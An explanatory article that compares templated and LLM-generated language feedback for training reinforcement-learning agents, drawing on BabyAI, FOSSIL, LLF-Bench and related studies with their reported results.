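# Templated and LLM-Generated Language Feedback for Training Agents

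## What is language feedback, and who or what writes it?

Language feedback is a comment, in words, on what a learning agent has done or should do next. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent usually receives a number after it acts, and training makes the actions that preceded high numbers more likely. Some researchers add sentences to these numbers or replace the numbers with sentences. People can write the sentences, but a program usually does, because an agent may take millions of actions in training, more than most people would want to comment on. The program can fill in stock sentences (templates) whenever a rule applies, or it can prompt a large language model (LLM), a network trained on large amounts of text, to reword the stock sentences or write its own comments. Much of the debate is over whether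 LLM-generated feedback is better than templated feedback.

### One mistake, four replies

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built *BabyAI*, a gridworld (a flat world of square cells) with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees a 7×7 patch of cells in front of it and gets a written task, such as "pick up the red ball". Its policy, the rule that uses the view and the task to pick the next action, such as turning or stepping forward, is a neural network. Researchers still use BabyAI. For example, *Minari* (2026) adds 170 datasets that cover every BabyAI level.

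The reward is a single number, a scalar. In the version that *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, an agent that finishes after $N$ steps, out of a permitted $H$, receives

$$r_N = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{N}{H}$$

and every other step earns 0. With a limit of 100 steps, fetching the ball in 40 earns 0.64. Fetching it on the very last step earns 0.1, and never fetching it earns nothing. Such a reward is sparse: it comes once, at the end, if it comes at all.

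Now suppose a grey box sits in the gap between two rooms, with the ball on the far side, and the agent walks into the box. It might get any of the four replies below, which are made up for illustration.

| Source | Reply |
|---|---|
| Reward function | 0 |
| Template with its slot filled | "There's a grey box blocking the way." |
| LLM that rewords the template | "You can't get through here, a grey box is in your path." |
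| LLM that writes its own comment | "You have walked into this box three times. Pick it up, drop it to one side and go through. The ball is in the next room." |

The zero reward is correct but gives the agent almost no information, because a good step towards the ball also gets zero. The agent can learn that bumping into boxes wastes time only by comparing many whole attempts.

The template names the obstacle by following a rule such as "if the agent tried to move and an object occupied the cell ahead, name the object". The program reads the object's colour and type from the simulator, so the sentence is true whenever the rule is right. The rule can produce only this kind of sentence, so an agent that walks in circles in an empty room gets no feedback from it.

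The LLM's own comment describes a pattern over several steps, suggests a way around and tells the agent where the ball is, and any of these could be wrong. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) includes a real prompt of this kind, which asks a language model to predict one possible future, judge whether its last action was optimal and, if not, explain in one sentence how to improve it. The prompt itself does not ensure that the answer matches the true state of the world.

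The main argument for giving agents feedback in sentences is that sentences carry more information than a scalar reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals can be captured as maximising the total of a scalar signal. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) quotes the hypothesis and objects that scalars capture far less than a verbal critique. Both could be right, since a number may be enough to define a goal and still be a poor way to explain a mistake. In *LLF-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that learn from language feedback, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) also argue that an agent given only rewards must work out what the task is while learning how to do it.

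But language feedback can also contain very little information. Cheng and colleagues point out that the template "You've received a reward of X" turns an ordinary reinforcement learning problem into a language problem, and this sentence contains exactly as much information as the number alone. More informative feedback helps only an agent that can use it. Cheng and colleagues assume the agent already understands language, which is reasonable for an LLM but not for a small network that starts from random weights.

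### Instruction or feedback, past or future

An instruction sets the task, and feedback responds to an attempt at it. Grammar alone does not distinguish them. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho et al., 2020) describes remarks like "You should have gone to the living room" as a retrospective version of a command. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He et al., 2024) further blurs the distinction by calling some of its feedback "hindsight instructions".

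*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) distinguishes language that is part of the task from language that only helps an agent learn it. This distinction suggests a better test, which is whether the agent still has a task when the sentence is removed. Removing "pick up the red ball" leaves the agent with nothing to do, while removing "there's a grey box blocking the way" leaves it with the same task and less help.

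*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by when language acts and what it changes. Under this scheme, the comment about the box might steer a single attempt without changing the policy, or it might go into the training data and alter every later attempt.

Hindsight feedback judges a past action, as in Xi and colleagues' example "You are getting too close to the enemy." Foresight feedback suggests the next action, as in their example "You should go right to get closer to the target." Cheng and colleagues divide each kind into positive and negative, so the four types are praise for a past action, criticism of a past action, a recommendation for the next action and a warning against one. Their fifth type states the reward in words.

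Foresight from an expert nearly gives the agent the answer. "Go right" contains the expert's action, so an agent that merely obeys will do well as long as it keeps receiving suggestions. Feedback such as "wrong direction" rules out one action, and the agent must still choose among the others.

Human teachers do not keep to this scheme. Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player collected objects and the other, who could see what the objects were worth, sent chat messages after each round. The teachers evaluated the learner's play ("Not a good move") in 63% of the rounds, described the task in 34%, and stated what the learner should have done in only 6%. Descriptions are hard to place in this scheme. "I think Yellow is bad" gives a fact about the task that is relevant to every later move, but it neither judges a particular action nor proposes one.

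### Content and wording

Feedback can vary in content (the information it gives the agent) and wording (how that information is phrased). Xi and colleagues call the first informativeness and the second diversity. They consider feedback most informative when it includes both hindsight and foresight, and more diverse when the same information is phrased in more ways. They had GPT-4 rewrite "You are doing well so far" into variants such as "Up until now, you're doing wonderfully", stored the variants in a pool, and drew one at random at each step. Cheng and colleagues wrote their paraphrases by hand, with roughly 4 to 20 versions of each instruction and each type of feedback.

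In both systems, hand-written rules decide what the agent hears about, and the paraphrases change only the wording. "LLM-generated feedback" can mean these reworded templates, or it can mean feedback that an LLM writes from a record of the attempt. The LLM can comment on something the templates missed only in the second case, but there it can also make things up, so an experiment on one kind of feedback is weak evidence about the other.

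Changing the wording of feedback can slightly change its content. For example, "wonderfully" is stronger praise than "well", and an agent could pick up on the difference.

### What the feedback source can see

The source of the feedback usually has access to facts that the agent lacks, called privileged information. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists typical examples from simulators, including contact forces, object positions, and terrain shape, which a physical robot may be unable to measure directly. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a driving system in which a teacher that has access to the true state of the scene trains a student that receives only camera images.

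Xi and colleagues use an expert's choice of action as the privileged information. At every step, their program works out what an expert policy would do and uses it to write the feedback, so no person has to watch the agent. The program compares the agent's last action with the expert's to produce the hindsight comment, and it turns the expert's next action into the foresight comment.

This makes it possible to produce accurate feedback with little effort, but the feedback can include facts that the agent cannot observe. For example, "The ball is in the next room" helps the agent now, but nothing in its 7×7 view would have revealed the ball's location. Once the messages stop, the agent has to go and look. The robotics text makes the more general point that a student may be unable to imitate a teacher exactly if the teacher relies on a fact the student cannot infer from its own observations.

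BabyAI comes with a bot, a hand-built program that solves the tasks and can suggest actions to a learner. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues designed the bot to use only what an agent could have found out by exploring, so it keeps track of which cells it has seen.

Language feedback can also give the agent privileged information. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), the student never sees the teacher's private knowledge directly and has to draw it out through conversation. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) treats the feedback itself as privileged information, available during training but not at test time. Doing well without feedback at test time is harder than doing well with it, so results from the two settings should be reported separately.

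### Two tools that recur

Several of the agents are variants of the Decision Transformer. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) recasts reinforcement learning as the kind of prediction problem that language models solve. A transformer, the network design behind LLMs, takes in a recorded attempt as one sequence with three entries for each step $t$: the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$ (the sum of the rewards from that step to the end), the state $s_t$, and the action $a_t$, in that order. The network learns to predict each action from what came before it, using a fixed set of past attempts, good and bad, without acting in the world.

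To run the trained agent, the user specifies a high return. The network predicts an action that tends to go with that return, the program subtracts the reward the action earns from the requested return, and the cycle repeats. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model trained only on random walks through a graph produces shortest paths when given the best return as its target. The method did well on benchmarks, but unevenly. Trained on 1% of a large dataset of Atari play, it was competitive with Conservative Q-Learning, a strong conventional method, on three of four games. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15.4 against Conservative Q-Learning's 104.2, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the method's central limitation as difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means joining a good first half of one attempt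 to a good second half of another.

In the ball task, only the final reward differs from zero, so the return-to-go this network receives is the same at every step of an attempt. It stays at 0.64 in an attempt that earned 0.64 and at 0 in a failed one. The returns separate good attempts from bad ones but don't indicate which steps were mistakes. A comment at each step can provide that information, and the format makes it easy to add one. Xi and colleagues put the task description at the front of the sequence and attach a feedback item $l_t$ to each step, after the action.

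The network takes numbers as input, so a sentence encoder turns that sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, trained an encoder on about a million pairs of sentences, each labeled for whether the sentences contradicted each other, one followed from the other, or neither. The trained encoder tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Xi and colleagues use a frozen Sentence-BERT in all their environments, which means that its weights stay fixed while the agent trains and only the policy learns.

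An agent with such an encoder already tolerates some paraphrasing. If it has learned how to respond to "there's a grey box blocking the way", the encoder should map "a box is in your path" to a nearby vector, though how near has to be measured. Similarity scores from Reimers and Gurevych's basic model had an average correlation of about 0.75 with human ratings across seven test sets, none of which involved gridworlds. The agent also has to distinguish "go left" from "go right", which are similar sentences by most standards.

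### The 2023 suggestion

Template language has long been common in this field. In 2019, Luketina and colleagues found that most work on language in reinforcement learning used synthetic language, because it made data easy to get and kept the problems manageable. In 2023, Sabrina McCallum and colleagues trained a modified Decision Transformer on templated feedback and found that it generalised better. They also suggested that prompting an LLM might supply the flexibility and scale that templates lack, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model judges outputs instead of people.

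That sounds like one idea, but it contains three claims, and any of them could hold without the others.

The coverage claim is that an LLM can give relevant feedback in more of the situations that call for it than templates can. Testing this requires an LLM that chooses what the feedback says. Wider coverage helps little if the extra comments are false, and Tayal and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from generating feedback to verifying it.

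The claim about wording is that an agent learns better when the same content is phrased in varied ways. A paraphrase pool is the right way to test this because it varies the phrasing and leaves the content mostly unchanged. For the same reason, success with a pool cannot show that LLMs cover more situations than templates do.

One argument for automatic feedback is that it saves labour, since nobody needs to hire human annotators. Xi and colleagues present their own framework in these terms. The argument favours automatic feedback over human feedback, but not obviously LLMs over templates, because a program can comment on any number of attempts once somebody has written the rules and the sentences. It also depends on a simulator or an expert to supply the privileged facts, and a real room has no simulator state for a rule to read. *FOSSIL* (2025), a study of language feedback for agents that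 act in visual environments, is more cautious and expects that step-by-step feedback in many embodied domains will need either human annotation or sophisticated reward models.

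## How is templated feedback built, and what do agents learn from it?

To produce templated feedback, a programmer writes detectors, which are pieces of code that check whether some event has just happened, such as the agent walking into a box. Each detector has a sentence with slots for the details. The sentences take minutes to write, but the detectors take more work, and the agent gets feedback only on events that have a detector.

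McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues wrote such a generator for BabyAI in *Is Feedback All You Need?* (2023), the workshop paper that suggested LLMs might do better than templates. Its Task Feedback tells the agent that it has completed part of its mission, and its Rule Feedback tells the agent that the action it just tried cannot work from its current position. On every other step, the agent receives the constant string "No feedback available."

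Rule Feedback depends only on how the gridworld works, not on the agent's mission. The detector compares the attempted action with the contents of the cell ahead and triggers feedback when the action has no visible effect, such as walking into a closed door, trying to open a wall, or trying to put one object on top of another.

Task Feedback depends on the mission. The program splits the mission into sub-goals and checks after each action whether the agent has met one. This is feasible in BabyAI because its instructions come from a small synthetic language, which Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose so that they could fully control what each instruction means. For example, "put X next to Y" always breaks down in the same way, unlike a request such as "tidy up a bit."

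The network expects a feedback item at every step, so it receives the constant string "No feedback available." when there is no other feedback. An agent that has seen enough attempts could also learn that this string means its last action was physically possible but completed nothing.

### One mission, message by message

The mission "put a yellow ball next to the green box" has four sub-goals: go to a yellow ball, pick it up, go next to the green box, and put the ball down there. Suppose a blue key lies in the agent's path while it carries the ball.

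| What the agent does | Rule that fires | Gist of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Steps into an empty cell | None | "No feedback available." |
| Arrives in front of a yellow ball | Task: go to the object | You have reached the right object |
| Picks the ball up | Task: pick up the object | You have picked up the right object |
| Tries to step onto the blue key | Rule: forward, with an object in the cell ahead | A blue key is blocking the way |
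| Arrives next to the green box | Task: go next to the object | You have reached the right place |
| Puts the ball down beside the box | Task: put next to the object | The same sentence as for arriving |

The last row looks like a mistake, because the published list of templates gives the same sentence for going next to the box and for putting the ball down beside it. The mistake may be only in the printed list and not in the code. If the code does the same thing, the agent reads the same praise after both steps, even though only the second completes the mission.

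In the 2023 generator, the agent gets the constant string if it picks up a red ball, carries the yellow ball away from the box, drops it in a corner, or turns in circles until time runs out. Task Feedback contains only praise, so the agent has to infer from the absence of praise that it made a wrong choice.

### What the 2023 agents learned

McCallum and colleagues trained modified Decision Transformers on eight BabyAI levels, using attempts from a random policy. They tested the models on missions with combinations of goal attributes that the training missions left out. To create this split, they generated many missions and filtered them by attribute.

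The agents received feedback either in addition to the return-to-go or the mission text, or in place of one of them. Feedback can partly replace the mission text because it reveals some of the mission, as when it praises an agent for reaching a yellow ball. Feedback improved performance on the held-out missions in some set-ups, both as an addition and as a replacement, but in others the agents with feedback did worse than those without it. Some agents kept the benefit when the messages were available only in training, so they must have learned something from the messages and not merely followed them.

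The gains are hard to interpret, partly because the data comes from a random policy. Such a policy presumably bumps into things often and rarely completes a sub-goal, so Rule Feedback should be far more common in the data than Task Feedback. An agent trained on this data might learn a lot about avoiding walls but little about completing missions.

The other problem is that the return-to-go in this experiment came from BabyAI's usual sparse reward, while agents received sentences during the episode. If agents with sentences did better, it could be because the information came in words, or simply because it came earlier and more often.

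### Sentences and rewards from the same rules

*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Amit Parekh and Alessandro Suglia, November 2025) compares language feedback with scalar rewards more fairly. It derives both from the same detectors, so they arrive with similar frequency.

The Rule Feedback stayed the same, but the Task Feedback now also includes criticism when the agent interacts with a distractor, an object that the mission does not require. Each message contains a judgement of the action, an explanation, and an exclamation that the program picks from a fixed list.

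For the scalar version, let $|G|$ be the number of sub-goals in the mission. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1/|G| & \text{if the agent completes a sub-goal} \\ -0.01 & \text{if the action fails} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the yellow-ball mission, each of the four sub-goals would earn 0.25 and the collision with the key would subtract 0.01. The return-to-go would start at 0.99, fall to 0.74 when the agent reaches the ball and to 0.49 when it picks the ball up, then rise to 0.50 after the collision. It would fall to 0.25 at the box and to 0 at the end. The return-to-go changes at exactly the steps where the agent would get a message.

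The match is imperfect. The feedback includes criticism for picking up a distractor, but these formulas have no separate term for it. There are also different sentences for finishing a sub-goal and finishing the whole mission, while the reward for the last sub-goal appears to be the same as for any other.

The agents learned by imitation, predicting the next action in recorded attempts. One dataset held about 12,000 efficient attempts by a planner. The other held about 4,000 of these plus 8,000 flawed ones. In the flawed attempts, a random action replaced the planner's with probability 0.5 or 0.75, and the planner then repaired any damage. Every attempt in both datasets eventually succeeded.

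*FOSSIL* reports these success rates, in per cent, for agents that faced something at test time that was absent from training:

| New at test time | No feedback, efficient attempts only | No feedback, flawed attempts included | Scalar rewards | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-shape combination | 16.9 | 15.1 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Colour | 13.5 | 14.1 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Location | 4.9 | 2.8 | 19.7 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
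| Longer compound instruction | 10.0 | 44.4 | 69.8 | 59.1 | 67.3 |
| Larger maze | 70.3 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| More obstacles | 82.2 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 83.9 |

The colour-shape test gives the clearest result. The training missions included yellow objects and balls of other colours, but no yellow balls, even as distractors. Seeing other agents' flawed attempts without comments did not help, and the success rate fell slightly, from 16.9% to 15.1%. When the same attempts came with comments or rewards that marked the mistakes, the success rate rose above 68%.

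Agents performed about equally well whether the feedback was a sentence or a numerical reward. Rewards were 1.6 points ahead on new colour-shape combinations, while language was 0.3 points ahead on larger mazes and one point ahead with more obstacles. Combining the two gave almost no further improvement.

The timing of the feedback did make a large difference. In a separate comparison, agents without feedback succeeded 12.7% of the time, agents with BabyAI's usual end-of-mission reward 13.7%, and agents with the step-by-step reward 69.5%. The end-of-mission reward was nearly useless here because every training attempt succeeded, so the returns barely differed. This gives reason to doubt that the 2023 gains over return-to-go came from language itself. However, the random attempts used in 2023 presumably included many failures, which would have made an end-of-mission reward more informative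 than in *FOSSIL*.

The demonstrations matter too. An agent that learned by trial and error, with the same step-by-step rewards and up to 36,000 attempts, scored close to chance. The imitation agents with language feedback reached 50.7% on new colour-shape combinations with a quarter of the data. When McCallum, Parekh and Suglia trained agents only on the flawed demonstrations, the success rate with language feedback fell from 68.0% to 61.2%, so agents can learn mostly from flawed examples if a planner has repaired each one.

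The large gap between 15% and 68% could also come from feedback given during the test, which only the agents trained with feedback received. An agent could pick up the wrong ball, read the criticism, and try the next ball. *FOSSIL* checks for this by ending the mission as a failure if the agent picks up any distractor. Under this rule, agents with feedback did about as well as before, while agents without it dropped to between 65% and 70% of their earlier performance. So the feedback agents were not simply trying every object. But the check used the kinds of mission that the agents had trained on, and trial and correction could still matter more when the goal is an object they have never seen.

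### Where the sentences did worse

Language feedback did clearly worse than rewards in two tests. In the test on unseen locations, the training missions never described the goal as being on the left, and the test missions always did. Language feedback reached 13.8% and rewards reached 19.7%. On longer compound instructions, language feedback was more than ten points behind.

To explain the first result, *FOSSIL* hypothesizes that the agents never properly connected spatial words to places, so sentences containing those words hindered them. This is plausible because the templates repeat details of the mission. A mission about an object on the left can produce a message containing a word the policy has never had to interpret, whereas a reward of 0.5 looks the same in every mission.

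But an unfamiliar word cannot be the whole explanation, because "yellow" was equally new in the colour test and language trailed by only 1.5 points there. Colours may be easier because the sentence encoder already places "yellow ball" near "red ball", and the agent should respond to both in much the same way. The encoder also places "left" and "right" close together, but they call for opposite actions.

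Neither signal worked well on locations in absolute terms. The best agent in that test, which had scalar rewards and an additional training task, succeeded only 21.3% of the time.

### Predicting the next message

That additional task is feedback prediction. At each step the network predicts the vector of the next message as well as the next action, and training penalises the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one. The policy does not take this prediction as input. The task is meant to make the network represent the consequences of an action, because it cannot predict "a key is blocking the way" without representing the key.

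Predicting feedback helped language agents most on compound instructions, where success rose from 59.1% to 66.1%. It added 1.7 points on new colour-shape combinations but lowered success by 2.4 points on mazes with more obstacles. Prediction was more useful in a test where the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, as a faulty motor might. Language agents that had learned to predict feedback kept 75% of their original performance in that test, about the same as agents with rewards.

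Bad messages were a bigger problem. When McCallum, Parekh and Suglia inserted random English sentences at random steps, avoiding any words that occur in the real feedback, the language agents' performance collapsed. It also collapsed when they removed the messages altogether. *FOSSIL* treats this as a good sign, since it shows that the agents use what the messages say rather than accidental patterns. It is also a serious weakness, because the agent needs a working feedback generator to reach 68%.

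Agents that received both messages and rewards, and also learned to predict the messages, kept 70% to 80% of their performance when the messages stopped. Neither the rewards nor the prediction task helped much without the other. This may be because the return-to-go still counts down as the agent completes sub-goals, which confirms its progress without messages, and because an agent trained to predict messages has less need to read them.

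This collapse seems inconsistent with the 2023 finding that some agents needed feedback only in training. The training data might explain the difference. In the 2023 data, praise was probably rare, so an agent often acted without it. In *FOSSIL*, every recorded attempt succeeds and a message follows each completed sub-goal, so an agent that picks up the right ball and gets no message faces a situation that did not occur in its training. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but dropping messages at random during training would be an easy way to do so.

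### What a sentence can add to a number

If a feedback sentence and a reward mark the same events, the sentence can add only information that the reward leaves out. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) worked out how much that extra information could help in theory.

In their example, an agent has to find a hidden sequence of $L$ correct steps, each from a set $S$ of possible steps, and gets feedback after each full attempt. Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the longest series of attempts in which the agent can still be badly wrong about the next attempt's reward, despite the feedback so far. The last column gives the size of each expression for six possible steps and a sequence of five, ignoring constant factors.

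| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | With $\lvert S\rvert = 6$, $L = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is correct | $\lvert S\rvert^{L}$ | 7,776 |
| Which step was the first mistake | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 30 |
| The correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct sequence | 1 | 1 |

An agent told only whether its attempt was correct has to search through whole sequences. If it is also told where the first mistake is, it can fix one step at a time, trying at most six options for each. If it is given the correction, it does not need to try options.

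By far the largest benefit of feedback comes from locating the mistake, which does not require language. A step number is enough, and so is a reward that drops by 0.01 at the failed step. This would explain why *FOSSIL* found a large gain from step-by-step signals but only a small difference between words and numbers. The sentences in *FOSSIL* also explain the failure, but the agent can usually see the reason already. For example, when a closed door blocks the agent, the door is visible in the cell straight ahead.

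Xu and colleagues also proved that feedback is no harder to learn from than the reward, by their measure, provided the agent can use the feedback to tell apart any two possibilities that would give different rewards. This holds only if the agent can interpret the messages, which a small network that has never learned what "left" refers to cannot do. As the result for unseen locations shows, such an agent can learn less from the sentences than from the rewards, even though the sentences contain at least as much information.

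*Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), an older experiment, shows what happens when the content of the sentences varies. The agent was placed in a gridworld with six closed rooms and given tasks such as moving a green triangle to a green square. After each attempt, a program compared the agent's path with a list of five sub-goals and sent the first one the agent had failed, for example "enter the blue room". The agent then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and corrections as input.

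Before any correction, the agent completed 0.066 of its sub-goals on average. One correction raised this to 0.46, and five raised it to 0.82. An agent that got all five sub-goals at the start, but no corrections, completed 0.73. It had more information but did worse than the agent with five corrections, perhaps because one relevant sentence at a time is easier to use than a list.

Co-Reyes and colleagues then changed the content of the corrections. After five corrections, the agent reached 0.56 when they gave directions, such as "goal room is southwest", and 0.09 when they indicated only whether it was right or wrong, such as "you are in the wrong room". Like the original corrections, both kinds were English sentences generated by rules, so the format cannot account for the difference. A version that received the total reward of each attempt instead of a sentence also did poorly in this world,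 but did reasonably well in a second task, where a simulated gripper pushed blocks.

The helpful sentences gave the agent privileged information, which *FOSSIL*'s mostly do not. The agent could not see into a room before opening its door, so "enter the blue room" revealed where the triangle was. A reward at the end of an attempt could not plausibly convey that. Templated feedback seems to add more to a numeric reward when it contains information the agent cannot see than when it describes what is in front of the agent.

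### The same method outside the gridworld

Cheng and colleagues applied templates to a much wider range of tasks in LLF-Bench. They took three types of feedback from research on education: how well the learner is doing now, explanations of why its past behaviour was good or bad, and suggestions about what to do or avoid next. They split explanations and suggestions into positive and negative ones, which gives the benchmark five types. A user can switch each type on or off, or have the program send a random selection at every step. The agent never sees the reward, which is used only to score it.

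Each of the eight sets of tasks needed its own way of finding something true to say:

| Task | What the program consults |
|---|---|
| Writing a poem with a fixed number of syllables per line | A pronouncing dictionary |
| Recommending films | A film database and the simulated user's preferences |
| Finding the minimum of a function | The function's gradient |
| Household tasks in a text game | An optimal sequence of actions, the reward and the list of valid commands |
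| Parking a car | The distance to the parking space, and collisions |

The first four support all five types of feedback. Parking supports only the statement of the reward and comments on past actions. Distance to the goal is enough to judge whether the last movement helped, but advice on steering would require a program that can park.

The poem task shows the limit of templated feedback most clearly. The program can use a dictionary to detect that the agent's second line has eight syllables instead of seven, but it has no similar reference for detecting that the line is dull.

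Cheng and colleagues hand-selected 4 to 20 paraphrases for each type of feedback in LLF-Bench, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 supplied some of the wording. They included paraphrases because LLMs can react differently to sentences that mean the same thing, and a developer could otherwise tune an agent to one phrasing. Studies of whether paraphrases also help agents learn have mainly used pools generated by LLMs.

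### What coverage costs

Even in BabyAI, templated feedback needs a fair number of rules. The agents in *FOSSIL* have six actions: turning left, turning right, stepping forward, picking up, dropping, and toggling, which opens doors and boxes. Turning always works. A forward step can fail because of a wall, a closed door or an object. Picking up can fail because the cell ahead is empty, it holds something fixed, or the agent's hands are full. Dropping and toggling have their own causes of failure. A rough count gives a dozen kinds of failure, and each needs a check to detect it and a sentence to describe it.

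Slots keep the number of templates down. One template can cover keys, balls and boxes in six colours, and adding a seventh colour requires no new template. But slots help only when a new object behaves like an old one. A programmer who adds a pane of glass, which blocks movement but not sight and might break, has to go through every action again. Someone who adds pushing has to work out how a push can fail for every kind of object. The work grows roughly with the number of actions times the number of kinds of object, multiplied by the number of ways each pairing can fail.

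These failures are all cases where an action has no effect. Many other actions work but don't help the agent, such as walking away from the ball. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia inserted random actions into their data. Two of the six possible actions are turns, which cannot fail, so at least a third of those random actions could not have triggered a message about a failed action, however wasteful they were.

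To detect wasted effort, a program needs information about what the agent should have done. A planner provides this, and Xi and colleagues use an expert policy the same way to comment on every step. This closes most of the gaps, but it requires an expert for every task, and the comments are narrower. A mismatch with the expert's action shows that the agent did something different, but not why that was worse or whether it was worse at all, since there are often several equally good routes to a ball.

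All of these rules also read the simulator's state. Checking whether there is a box in the cell ahead takes one line of code in a gridworld, where the program stores the contents of every cell. A robot with a camera needs computer vision to check this, so the template is only as accurate as the vision system. Where people or trained models have to supply the feedback instead, *FOSSIL* expects sentences to cost more than scalar rewards. If the two work about equally well, as they did in most of its tests, that is a reason to use scalar rewards in such settings, unless the sentences contain information that scalar rewards can't convey.

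### What templates do well

When a simulator is available, filling in a template takes negligible computing time, whereas prompting an LLM at every step would be slow and expensive. Cheng and colleagues give this as one reason for using synthetic feedback in their benchmark, and they add that feedback from a prompted LLM makes the evaluation more variable.

Templates are also repeatable. Given the same state, action and random seed, the program produces the same message, so a researcher who changes one thing about an agent can attribute the result to that change. *FOSSIL* depended on this to compare sentences with rewards. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia could attach a number to each event only because their rules listed the events explicitly, and they avoided LLM-written feedback so that its inconsistencies would not affect the comparison.

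Templated messages are only as accurate as the rules that generate them. A faulty rule produces the same error every time it applies, possibly millions of times in one training run, but such errors are easy to find and fix. The whole set of BabyAI templates fits in an appendix, where a reader can notice that two different achievements share one sentence, and correcting that takes one line of code. Errors in LLM feedback, however, vary from message to message, so someone has to look for them in the output.

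## How do language models write feedback, and how often are they wrong?

How often an LLM's feedback is wrong depends largely on how much the prompt leaves the LLM to decide. This can range from only the wording to the whole judgement of what happened.

### How much the model decides

| What the model decides | What the prompt contains | What comes out | What limits invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | A template and a request for variants | Dozens of sentences with the same meaning | A person can read them all before training |
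| Wording, and which facts to mention | A record of the attempt, plus facts from the simulator | A short diagnosis | The supplied facts, as far as they go |
| Wording, facts and judgement | A record of the attempt, as text or images | A verdict, a diagnosis and often a suggested fix | The output format and, in some systems, training |

A model that only rewords templates, such as GPT-4 in Xi and colleagues' system, is given no information about the agent's situation, so it cannot misdescribe it. It can still make a template worse. For example, "Your path isn't clear" is a fair paraphrase of "there's a {object} blocking the way", but it drops the object's name. A person can catch such errors by reading the pool of paraphrases. A bad paraphrase that is missed does limited harm, because in a pool of 80 it appears in about one of every 80 messages from that template.

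In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train LLM agents with the help of a critic, a language model that comments on the agent's attempts. Their method is close to the middle row of the table. They give the critic the task, a record of the attempt, the scoring criteria and the official score, and instruct it to treat the score as correct. They also limit it to one or two general suggestions, with no praise or references to specific details. A critic that follows these instructions cannot call a failed attempt a success and has little room to misreport details, but it still has to guess why the attempt failed.

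A stricter version would let the model choose only from a list of detected events. In BabyAI, detectors could report that the agent has bumped into a grey box three times and has not opened the door on its left, and the model would pick the fact worth mentioning. As long as the model added nothing else, its feedback would be as accurate as the detectors.

When the model also judges what happened, researchers have relied on output formats and training to limit its mistakes.

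### Reflections on a fixed form

Chowdhury, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *LAGEA*, used a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, to explain the failures of a simulated robot arm. Each round of training works like this:

1. The arm attempts a task, such as opening a drawer, for up to 500 steps.
2. The program sends several frames of the attempt to Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM. The prompt also contains the task instruction, a list of error codes, one example each of a success and a failure, and a short history of recent attempts.
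3. The VLM fills in a form with fixed fields. It decides whether the attempt succeeded, picks an error code, explains it in one sentence, lists the key frames, suggests a fix and states its confidence. If the form breaks the required format, the program asks again.
4. GPT-2, an older language model, turns the text into a vector of 768 numbers. Small networks map this vector and the camera images into a shared space, where the program can measure how similar they are.
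5. The program converts changes in similarity into a reward for each step, and the arm's policy trains on these rewards.

The five error codes are interacting with the wrong object, approaching from a bad direction, failing to grasp, using too little force, and drifting away from the goal.

For the last step, let $\psi_t$ be the similarity between the camera image at step $t$ and the feedback. The feedback reward is

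$$r_t^{\text{fb}} = w_t \tanh\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\tau$ sets the scale. The weight $w_t$ is largest around key frames, which are moments when the arm is near the goal or its progress changes sharply. A step therefore earns a positive reward when it makes the scene more similar to the feedback. The program mixes this with a reward for approaching the goal, and it reduces the influence of both as the arm improves.

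So the arm never receives the feedback sentence as input. The robot is rewarded for getting closer to a description of its own failure, but the networks in step 4 learn from the environment's success signal to place images of successful steps near that description and images of failed steps far from it. Some of the useful information in the reward must therefore come from the environment rather than the VLM, which may make the method less sensitive to bad reflections.

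The form keeps the VLM from rambling, but it doesn't ensure that the content is true. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' examples, the arm successfully pressed a button from above. The VLM's completed form credits a good grasp, explains that the gripper grasped the button, and gives a confidence of 0.9, although pressing a button doesn't require a grasp. The VLM may have picked a familiar code and written an explanation to fit, which a format check can't detect.

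Even so, the structured forms worked much better than free text. Across six test settings, the arm succeeded 98.9% of the time with forms and 78.9% with free text. Nearly all of the gap came from two settings. In one version of the button task, the arm succeeded 93.3% of the time with forms and 10% with free text. In a pushing task, the rates were 100% and 66.7%. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference to free text that was wordy, ambiguous or irrelevant.

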